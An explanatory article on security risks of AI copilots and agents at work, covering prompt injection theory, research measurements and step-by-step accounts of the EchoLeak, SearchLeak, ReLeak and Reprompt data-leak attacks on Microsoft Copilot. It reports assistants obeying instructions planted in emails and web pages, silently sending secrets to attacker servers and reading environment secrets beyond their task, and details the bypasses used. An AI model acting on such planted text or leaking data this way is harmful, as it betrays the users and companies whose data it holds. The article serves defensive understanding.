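# Security risks of AI copilots and assistants in software and workplaces

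## What are AI copilots and assistants, and what access do they get at work?

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model and embedded in other software, where it answers questions and does tasks for the user. Many people call it a copilot, after the brand name that Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub use for theirs. The language model takes in text and produces text in response. The program around it fetches documents, passes them to the model, and carries out the operations specified in the model's output. Assistants are now built into mail programs, word processors, code editors, web browsers, and the automated systems that build and release software.

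An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps by itself using tools, which are functions it can call, such as searching mail, running a command or fetching a web page. Most products now work partly as agents. *Nadella Puts AI at the Center of Workplace Collaboration* (Davis, 2026) describes a version of Microsoft Copilot that combined chat, coding and autonomous agents, with plugins that connected to business systems such as Salesforce.

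The security risks of these programs come from what makes them useful. An assistant reads its user's private material and text that strangers wrote, and it acts with someone's permissions.

### A request to an office assistant

Suppose a finance manager types "summarise this week's mail about the merger" into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite. Microsoft says Copilot first searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which programs reach a company's mail, chats, files and calendars, and adds what it finds to her request before passing it to the model. This step is called retrieval, or "grounding" in Microsoft's terminology. According to Microsoft, the search matches meaning as well as exact words, so it can find a message about "the acquisition" that never mentions a merger. It can also reach beyond the company's own files. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot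 for Microsoft 365*, an older walk-through, lists web search results, Salesforce records and SQL databases among the possible sources.

The program then assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce an answer. It includes the vendor's standing instructions, the manager's sentence, and the messages the search returned. Because the model receives all of this as text, an outsider can sometimes plant instructions in a message and have the model follow them. This attack is called prompt injection.

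The model returns either an answer or a tool call. A tool call names a tool and the inputs for it. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the context for another pass through the model. An older Microsoft diagram shows these stages for the question "Do I have any work assigned to me?" The Copilot service looks up which plugins the user has, picks the most relevant one, queries it, and reports two items from a task-tracking program. For the merger summary, the model might call a tool to search the mail again or to check the calendar for the next board meeting.

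Last, the application displays the answer and stores the exchange in the manager's chat history. If the answer contains an image, the application may fetch it from an outside address, and the address itself can carry data out of the company. Security people call this exfiltration, the movement of data out to someone who is not entitled to it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns about this risk in coding assistants.

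Microsoft says Copilot's access is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", so it cannot open a personnel folder that the manager cannot open. This restricts which messages the assistant may read, but it doesn't take into account who wrote them. A stranger can place text in a mailbox that the assistant searches by sending the manager an email. The limit also doesn't help where the company has shared files too widely by mistake, because then the manager's own permissions are too broad.

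### A request to a coding agent

A developer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor. A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. The agent runs the test through the shell, the part of the operating system that executes typed commands, and adds the error message to the context. It then opens the source file that the error points to, and may also open the documentation or the bug report. The model produces a correction, and the agent writes it to disk and runs the test again, repeating the process if the test still fails. In *Your AI Coding Assistant Has Root Access*, Fisher (2026) describes working in much the same way. He writes a plan, and Claude Code generates the code, saves it and may then execute it.

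According to OWASP, the agent may also install packages (ready-made code that other people publish), use the network and push finished changes to the team's shared repository. A cautious developer approves each command before it runs, but OWASP notes that many developers switch on a mode that accepts everything automatically.

An agent normally runs with the permissions of the developer's ordinary account on the machine. Fisher's title overstates this a little, since root is the all-powerful account on a Unix system. The ordinary account still gives broad access, and as Fisher points out, an agent can get access to any file on the system, including files well outside the project it is working on. In the office example, Microsoft's service checks each time the model accesses data. A developer's laptop may have no such check, and OWASP says that a compromised agent context "has the same blast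 radius as a compromised developer workstation".

### Secrets, sandboxes and the Model Context Protocol

The most valuable data an assistant can reach is often a short secret, which is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Anyone who copies a secret can usually use it from anywhere. Mailboxes contain secrets because colleagues send each other passwords and websites send password-reset links. Software projects store them in key files and configuration files, often one named `.env`. Others are in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Build systems keep their own store of secrets so they can publish software without a person logging in.

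OWASP advises developers to keep secrets out of the project folder and put them in environment variables or in a vault, a service that releases them only to authorised programs. This protects secrets well from an assistant that only reads project files, but less well from an agent that runs commands, because a program started from the developer's terminal normally inherits the variables set there. OWASP mentions environment variables among the data that an agent may pass along in a tool call.

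A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, such as a virtual machine that contains only the project. An agent in this sandbox could still fix the failing test, but it could not read the developer's login keys. Sandboxing applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella told investors on 28 October that the company had introduced "Microsoft Execution Containers" to confine agents on Windows and other systems, and that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were adopting them.

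The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives assistants access to outside tools and data. Whoever runs a database or a ticketing system can set up one MCP server for it, and any compatible assistant can then use the tools that server offers. Fisher notes that a simple coding job doesn't need MCP, which is used when the agent has to query a database, for example, or read bug reports held elsewhere. The server also supplies a written description of each tool. These descriptions become part of the model's context, so the model receives text written by the server's developer.

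The standard has spread quickly in business software. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it was making more than 650,000 actions available through MCP in Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance and personnel. It said agents using them would be subject to the same permissions and audit trails as any other user.

### Who can put text before an assistant

An assistant's risk depends on the combination of what it reads and what it can do. The risk is modest if the assistant reads strangers' text but can only display a summary, or if it can take powerful actions but reads only what its owner typed. Few workplace products are limited in either way.

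| Kind of assistant | What it reads | What it can do | Who can put text before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Mail, chats, files, calendars, meeting records; web results and business systems if connected | Answer questions, draft and edit documents, call plugins, carry out multi-step tasks | Anyone who can send the user a message or invitation or share a file; authors of web pages that a search returns |
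| Code editor or command line | Source files, error output, bug reports, documentation, package release notes, web pages, MCP tool descriptions | Edit files, run commands, install packages, use the network, push code | Contributors to the project; anyone who can file a bug report; authors of packages, web pages and MCP servers |
| Browser | The open page and often other tabs, including pages behind the user's logins | Click, fill in forms and move between sites where the user is logged in | Anyone who publishes a page, or posts a comment, review or advertisement on one |
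| Build pipeline | Proposed code changes with their titles, descriptions and comments | Review and alter code; in some set-ups, use the organisation's secrets and release software | Anyone who can propose a change, which on a public project can mean anyone with an account |

A browser assistant works inside sessions the user has already logged in to, so its clicks on a bank's or employer's site look to that site like the user's own. It may also keep a record of the pages it visits. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, Copilot Actions in the Edge browser takes screenshots of the pages it works on and keeps them for up to 30 days.

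An assistant may run without an individual user in the build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases code whenever someone proposes a change. It uses the organisation's credentials, and a stranger can trigger it by proposing a change. OWASP describes this as "confused deputy at scale". A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

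### How widely organisations use them

Microsoft's figures are the largest. In July 2026 Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A paid seat is a licence bought for one person, whether or not that person ever uses it. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, said the total was up from 20 million a quarter earlier and equalled roughly seven percent of the suite's commercial customers. It added that many buyers get discounts of 20 to 40 percent. In January, when the total was 15 million, Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that it excluded consumer subscriptions and people using the more basic Copilot Chat. The July total is still the latest, because Microsoft gave no new user numbers with its October results, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Microsoft did say then that daily users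 had risen by nearly half in a quarter.

GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, had 50 million users in July by Microsoft's count, which very likely includes free accounts. An earlier total of 20 million included people on the free plan, and only 4.7 million people were paying subscribers in January 2026, according to Jacobs in *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*. Pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) are a better sign of what coding agents do. By October, agents from all vendors were opening more than a third of all pull requests on GitHub, Nadella said on the October call.

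Government statistics show more modest use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of American firms, and 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees, had used AI in the survey period that ended on 3 May. The survey asks whether a business used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in producing goods or services, so the older figures are not comparable. Since most firms are small, counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is in use. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is the share of employment at firms with some AI use, not the share of workers who use it.

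*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. About two in ten respondents overall said their organisations were scaling coding agents. Respondents were describing their employers, and most were senior. Of the 1,490 who described using AI in their own jobs, 1,078 were executives or senior managers. Such people know what the company has bought, but perhaps less about what staff have connected to it.

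None of these sources measures how many assistants can read company data and act on it, which is what matters most for security. The Census question, for example, would count a firm whose only AI is a chatbot in a browser tab with no connection to anyone's email.

### What wide adoption does to a single flaw

Microsoft calls Copilot "a shared service". Customers' data stays separate, but their requests all run through the same software, which Microsoft operates. If that software has a flaw in how it assembles the context or displays an answer, every customer with the affected feature has the flaw at the same time, and an attacker who finds a working method can try it on any of them. Companies installed older office software themselves, so an attacker had to look for those that were behind on their updates.

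The same arrangement speeds up repairs, because the vendor can fix a flaw on its own servers for every customer without anyone installing anything. This is a large advantage over waiting for customers to install updates when researchers report a flaw privately before criminals find it. If criminals found it first, customers still need to learn what data was taken, and for that they depend heavily on what the vendor logged and chooses to disclose. Coding agents and editor extensions run on developers' own machines, so fixes for them have to arrive there as updates. A fix on Microsoft's servers also won't correct file-sharing permissions that a customer set carelessly.

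The literature on AI assistants often refers to software flaws by their public identifiers, called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. Each consists of the year someone reserved the number or published the flaw, followed by a serial number. OWASP gives the example of CVE-2026-39313, a flaw in versions of mcp-framework (a toolkit for MCP) before 0.2.22 that let anyone crash a server without logging in by exhausting its memory. Users can learn from such an entry which version to move to. Users of a hosted service have no version to install, and vendors have not always issued CVE numbers for flaws they fixed on their own servers.

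The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 counted as high and from 9.0 as critical. The formula combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the network, with no login and no action by the victim, scores 7.5 if its only effect is to expose all the system's data or to take the system down. If the victim first has to click on something, the score falls to 6.5. A flaw that is equally easy to exploit without a login or a click scores 9.8 if it lets an attacker read everything, alter everything and shut the system down. Vendors usually publish this base score, which does not depend on how many people use the product.

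## Why do assistants follow instructions planted in what they read?

Prompt injection comes from the way language models process text, whereas most software flaws with a CVE number are coding mistakes that a programmer can correct. A vendor can close the route an attacker used, but the model behind the assistant will still sometimes follow instructions a stranger wrote.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

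The model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A token gets the same starting numbers whether the finance manager typed it or a stranger did. The model then predicts what text comes next, and anything in the sequence can influence the prediction.

Developers do mark the source of each part of the context with role tags, such as "system" for the vendor's instructions, "user" for the manager's request and "tool" for a retrieved email. They also train the model to rank these roles. In the usual ranking, which *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) sets out, a system instruction outranks a user's, and a user's outranks anything in a retrieved document. But training only makes a model less likely to obey text inside a tool tag, whereas an operating system refuses every time someone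 without permission tries to open a file.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from that activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they wrapped real users' messages in tool tags, which roughly matches the case of a command hidden in a web page. In the four models they examined, the classifier still put the average probability that this text came from a user at 76 to 88 percent, which shows that the way the text sounded had more effect than its tag.

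The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 percent when it registered most strongly. This correlation could have other causes, but a separate test on harmful chat requests gives better evidence that style matters. The team added text to the requests that imitated the model's own reasoning. Rephrasing that text in a different style, while keeping its argument, reduced the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

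A model may also detect signs of an attack and comply anyway. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports tests in which small models played a customer service agent and received 300 queries, some of them attacks typed directly into the chat. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the model studied most closely, the early layers already distinguished attacks from harmless questions, but interventions before layer 19 hardly changed whether the model complied. Better detection inside the model might therefore not be enough to stop it from complying.

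### Direct and indirect prompt injection

An attacker who types a malicious instruction to the assistant is using direct prompt injection. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instruction in something the assistant will read later, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person typing was the attacker. In an indirect attack, that person is the victim and may never see the instruction.

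The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. For example, invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser when a user had the page open. They also pointed out that an attacker can trick someone into copying such text from the attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot.

The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and he uses it more narrowly than many people do now. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. He uses "jailbreaking" for talking a model into producing forbidden content. He insists on the distinction because developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, thinking the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker.

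### The confused deputy

The idea of the confused deputy is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also tell it which file to use for debugging output. One user told it to use the company's billing file, which was in the protected directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

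As Hardy points out, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. For the compiler to write the output to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which he did not have.

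An office assistant is in a similar position. It holds the manager's permissions, and a stranger's email can supply the instruction, much as the user at Tymshare supplied the file name. When the assistant opens a confidential message, the mail system allows it because the manager is permitted to read it. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. His compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and for debugging, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But a model produces a tool call from everything in its context, and no line of code records whose sentence led to it.

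The damage a confused assistant can do depends on how much authority it has. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes two ways agents get too much. In a capability-intent mismatch, the agent's tools can do more than its task requires. For example, a coding agent that only has to review some files may have a shell and use it to change other files. Ambient authority is access that the agent inherits from the environment where it runs, for example through cloud login keys stored in environment variables.

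Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested these risks in an agent built on GPT-5.1, with ten runs for each condition. The agent used the shell in four runs of a task that needed only file reading and writing. In the test of ambient authority, it accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs, and in none after he cleared them. It followed instructions planted in project files in nine runs, and in five after he added a content filter. Ten runs are too few to say how much the filter helped. Clearing the secrets worked regardless of what text the model received, whereas the filter had to recognise the malicious text.

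### The lethal trifecta

An attacker who confuses an assistant can steal data when the assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta."

Suppose the finance manager's company is about to buy a competitor, and her mailbox contains a message from the chief executive with the price. A stranger sends her what looks like a newsletter about the merger, with hidden instructions telling an assistant to find the price and include it in the web address of an image. She never opens the newsletter. On Friday she asks the assistant for a summary of the week's merger mail, and its search retrieves both messages. The model writes a reasonable summary and adds the image. When her mail program tries to load the image from the stranger's server, the server records the address with the price in it.

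The company could prevent this theft of the merger price by barring the assistant from confidential mail. But then the assistant couldn't do what the user asked, which was to summarise the merger mail.

It could instead let the assistant read only messages from colleagues. This would block the newsletter, but it would also block messages from the seller's lawyers and the company's bank, so the summary would leave out half the negotiation. The protection would also fail if a colleague forwarded the newsletter to her.

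The company could instead close the exits by preventing the assistant from loading outside images, displaying outside links, fetching web pages or sending mail. The model might still follow the planted instructions, but the price would stay inside the company. The manager would have to send the summary to the board herself, and she couldn't ask the assistant for the competitor's current share price. For this task, that is the smallest loss of the three. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws this way. But they have to find every exit, because even a link the user clicks can carry data out.

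Blocking the ways an assistant can send data out prevents theft but does little against other attacks. Greshake and colleagues warned that planted text can also make an assistant give a false summary, so the manager could still get the wrong closing date for the merger. If the assistant can delete mail, a stranger might also use planted text to make it do so.

People can also create the combination by accident. Someone might connect one MCP server that reads the company's files and another that fetches web pages. Neither server would have all three parts on its own, and no vendor could fix the result.

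### The "Silent Egress" experiment

The manager in the example would have had no reason to be suspicious, because the summary she got was good. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) from eBay measured how often a theft goes unnoticed like this. They built an agent on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put a secret in its context. Each time, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The program automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context, including parts a human visitor wouldn't normally see.

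The researchers planted instructions in one of four places: the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through a chain of redirects. The instructions told it to send the secret to the attacker's server, whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. They counted a leak whenever the attacker's server received a request from the agent, regardless of the agent's answer.

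Requests reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88 percent. In 95 percent of those runs, the on-screen answer contained no sign of this. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the planted instructions were clearly the cause. The attack worked in 238 of 240 runs when the agent had to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to split the secret. The 185 figure overstates the attacker's success, since a run counted even if only one piece arrived. The paper's other figures on splitting also need caution. It reports that part of the secret appeared in the first request in 26 percent of the split runs, but in the first three requests in only 16 percent, which is impossible under its own definition.

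Lan and colleagues also tested defences on the version that had leaked the secret in all 30 runs. Putting tags around the page's text and telling the model that anything inside was untrusted data made no difference to the number of leaks. A warning in the system prompt reduced the number to 20, and the warning and tags together reduced it to 17. When the program allowed requests only to approved domains, the secret never leaked, although the agent tried to send it in every run.

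The team acknowledges that the set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt was minimal, and the model was small. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. Other results are mixed. When Ye and colleagues planted an ordinary fake command in a web page, all but one of their models obeyed it at most 2 percent of the time. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. The 88 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often commercial assistants leak. The finding about visible answers should apply to them better, because a tool call and the visible answer are separate outputs in any agent. A company that reviews only what its assistant tells people could miss most thefts of this kind.

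### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website takes whatever a visitor types in the surname box and pastes it into such a command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may run it and return every customer's record.

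Programmers have a reliable remedy, the parameterised query. The website sends the command with a blank where the surname should go, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the visitor's text only as a surname, whatever that text contains.

Willison (2025) thinks planted instructions work for the same reason as SQL injection. The program joins all the text together, so the model can't distinguish tokens by their source. He makes this comparison in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a note on an attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim.

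In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, technical director David C agrees that the attacks look alike. He gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction to approve him in a CV that a recruiting system's model will score. But he objects that the comparison leads security staff to expect a similar remedy. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A model only predicts the next token, and it has no separate input for the CV that it will treat only as data. He concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

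David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the harm. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be wrong for the job. He also worries about timing, citing SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to change common practice.

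His account of models is slightly too strong. The classifier of Ye and colleagues could recognise role tags around neutral text, so the models do distinguish a user's text from a tool's. They fail when the style of the text conflicts with its tag. This is still a serious weakness, because the attacker chooses the style, but developers could try to strengthen the distinction the models already make.

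### Can training or a new architecture separate the two?

Some researchers try to train models to put higher-ranking instructions first by showing them many conflicts with lower-ranking ones and rewarding them for following the higher one. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), this made models more robust when researchers introduced the method in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini trained on such conflicts resisted prompt injection better than the original on two benchmarks, with no change to its system instructions. Most of the added safeguards that had helped the original model helped the retrained one less, and a few made it worse.

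Ye and colleagues doubt that this kind of training teaches a model to recognise where text came from. They think it mostly teaches the model what known attacks look like, and they point to models that score almost perfectly on benchmarks but fail against people who keep adjusting their attacks. They examined the internals of only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A differently trained model might keep the roles apart, and their classifier would be a good way to test this.

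Other proposals would change the model's design. *ASIDE* (2025) would build the separation of instructions and data into the architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists further ideas, including regions of the context whose contents can inform an answer but can't authorise an action. The survey treats these as research directions and warns that "merely decorative" labels are no use.

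Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make today's designs perfectly safe. Part of their proof limits how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal representations. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0, when both kinds have identical distributions of representations, to 1, when the distributions don't overlap and the error rate can reach zero. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1 percent of the time.

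For single tokens the overlap is certain, because trusted and untrusted text both contain words like "the". But after a model's first layers, the numbers for each token also reflect the text around it, including any role tags. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that these representations overlap too. The assumption is plausible for current models, given how easily style overrides tags. Even so, the proof sets no minimum for the error, which could be very small. It also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

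Training may reduce these attacks, as its supporters say, and still not stop all of them, as David C says. A company's risk depends on how often the attacks still succeed and how often an attacker can try. Suppose training cuts the success rate of a planted email from 10 percent to 1 percent. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 employees with the same assistant can then expect about 10 successes instead of 100. That is a big improvement, but he may need only one success to learn the price of the merger.

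## How have office assistants been made to leak company data?

Security researchers have repeatedly got office assistants to send private data to an outside server. In most published cases, an email or a link contained instructions for the assistant to put the data in a web address, which some program then requested. The best documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required one email and no click from the user. The firm Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June. EchoLeak resembles the theft of the merger price described earlier, except that Microsoft had several protections in place and the researchers got past all of them.

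Microsoft 365 Copilot is sold to companies, while Copilot Personal is a consumer chatbot with its own website. They are easy to confuse because Microsoft has more than 80 products called Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's blog post. A flaw in one doesn't necessarily exist in the other, although one attack method worked on both.

### EchoLeak, step by step

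The attacker first needs Copilot to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, explains how his team at Aim managed this. (Willison's note of the same title comments on Ravia's report.) Search by meaning usually turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. A short email on one subject therefore matches only questions on that subject. Ravia's team wrote one long email, expecting the search system to split it into passages. They gave each passage a heading on a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is hard to tell how long an attacker would have had to wait. No protection applied at this stage, because Copilot searched mail from strangers along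 with everything else.

Microsoft had a filter to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The company calls such attacks cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). The email got past the filter because it addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Coworkers often ask each other to look things up, so the filter had little to distinguish the email from an ordinary request. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic examples to train such filters on.

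The instructions directed the model to the most sensitive information in its context, which could include the chat history and any file or message that Copilot had fetched for the conversation. Microsoft's permission check didn't prevent this because the victim had permission to read all of it. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company got the model to use data from inside it. Copilot apparently had no rule against that. However, the attacker could not get information that Copilot had not fetched.

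To get the data out, the model had to put it in a web address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The researchers had the model write the link a different way, which Copilot left in place, so the attack worked if the victim clicked the link. They then wrote an image the same way, because a browser loads images without a click.

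Another protection was the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's own services were. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch any address a visitor supplied, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A similar service in Microsoft Teams did not require an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then sent the attacker's server a request whose address contained the victim's data.

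Copilot normally mentions the messages it used, which might have led the victim to the email. The researchers prevented this by writing in the email that its reader should never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list the same bypasses in a case study from George Washington University. Among other remedies, they propose access control based on provenance, in which an assistant's access to data would depend on where the text in its context came from. This would address the scope violation, whereas the other protections did not check whose instructions the model was following.

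Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, while Willison described it as an extended variant of thefts he had already seen in a dozen products. Both assessments are reasonable. The method was familiar, and Embrace The Red traces leaks through images back to Bing Chat. But earlier attacks usually needed the victim to click something or point the assistant at a malicious page, whereas with EchoLeak the victim only had to use Copilot normally and ask a question that brought up the email.

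Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that to develop the attack, the team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned internally. A criminal group could justify that effort if it expected to use the method on many companies.

### SearchLeak: a link instead of an email

A year later, another security firm, Varonis, got data out of the same product in a different way. The attack in *SearchLeak* (2026) began with a link to Copilot's search page that contained text for the search box, as links to search engines often do. When the victim clicked the link, the page passed this text to Copilot, which treated it as a prompt and followed any instructions in it.

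The attacker no longer had to wait for Copilot to retrieve an email. Copilot also received the instructions as the user's own request, so even a model that perfectly distinguished users' text from retrieved text would have followed them. The attacker could tell Copilot what to search for and was not limited to what the victim happened to ask about. However, the victim had to click a link once. Varonis points out that the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that block suspicious links would probably have let it through.

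Copilot's answer contained an image in HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. Microsoft's protection against such images converted the answer to harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the conversion took place. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

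The content security policy failed for the same reason as in EchoLeak, but through Bing instead of Teams. Bing can fetch a picture from a given address to search for similar ones. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. The list Ravia published in June 2025 already included Bing's domain, along with more than two dozen others. After EchoLeak, Microsoft still allowed at least one service on that list that could fetch an outside address.

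Varonis says the attack could have exposed emails, meeting details, salary information and acquisition plans. Its walk-through extracts the subject line of one email, which contains a security code. Subject lines often contain such codes, and a thief who already has someone's password could use one to log in. The attack could plausibly have exposed the other material too, because Copilot could search all of it, but the walk-through doesn't show anyone extracting a long document.

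### ReLeak: three more ways out

After Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, the former Aim researchers went back to Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 3 December 2026 they published three new zero-click attacks, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this time the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. If agents can do much of this work, three months of expert effort may no longer be a good estimate of what such an attack takes.

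All three attacks began with an email that Microsoft's filter again failed to stop. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed it when the email presented it as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. (The headline is misleading, since the "hackers" were Cato's researchers.) The change of wording mattered, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Copilot didn't ask the victim for approval before sending the data.

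The first route was similar to SearchLeak's. Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image, and Bing fetched the address. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the Cato team reported ReLeak to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, within about two months of Varonis publishing its own attack through Bing in June.

In the second route, Copilot created a document containing a web address with the stolen data in it and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. One of Microsoft's background services then inspected the file and visited the address. The researchers did this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. No browser was involved, so the content security policy had no effect. Punto Informatico adds that the data could leave after the chat had ended. Watching Copilot's answer would not have let a victim stop the leak.

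The third route used the code interpreter, a feature that lets Copilot write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft's documentation says the sandbox where these programs run blocks outgoing network traffic. But, as TechRadar explains, the sandbox relied on settings that routed programs' traffic through an intermediary. Code running inside the sandbox could remove those settings and connect to the internet directly. The network outside the sandbox should have blocked the connection regardless of these settings.

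Each of the three routes was enough by itself, and an attacker could switch to another if Microsoft closed one. Cato's researchers did not show all three working together in one attack. They concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. This is fair about the underlying weakness, since text from a stranger could still direct Copilot. But it is hard to judge Microsoft's progress from successful attacks alone, because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts its newer protections stopped. Cato also has a financial interest in the conclusion, because it sells security products for AI.

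### Attacks on the consumer product

Varonis used instructions in a link to attack Copilot Personal before it tried the method on the enterprise product. It published the Copilot Personal attack, called Reprompt, in January 2026, and The Hacker News described it in *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). When the victim clicked a link to Copilot, the text in the link started the attack. Copilot's safeguards against leaking data checked only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. Their server could then keep sending new instructions, even after the victim had closed the chat. Inspecting the link would not have revealed these later instructions.

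Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it. Five months later, SearchLeak used the same kind of link against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis says its researchers were surprised that this worked, because companies expect the enterprise product to have additional protections. Companies that read in January that they were safe from Reprompt were correctly informed, but Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same underlying weakness.

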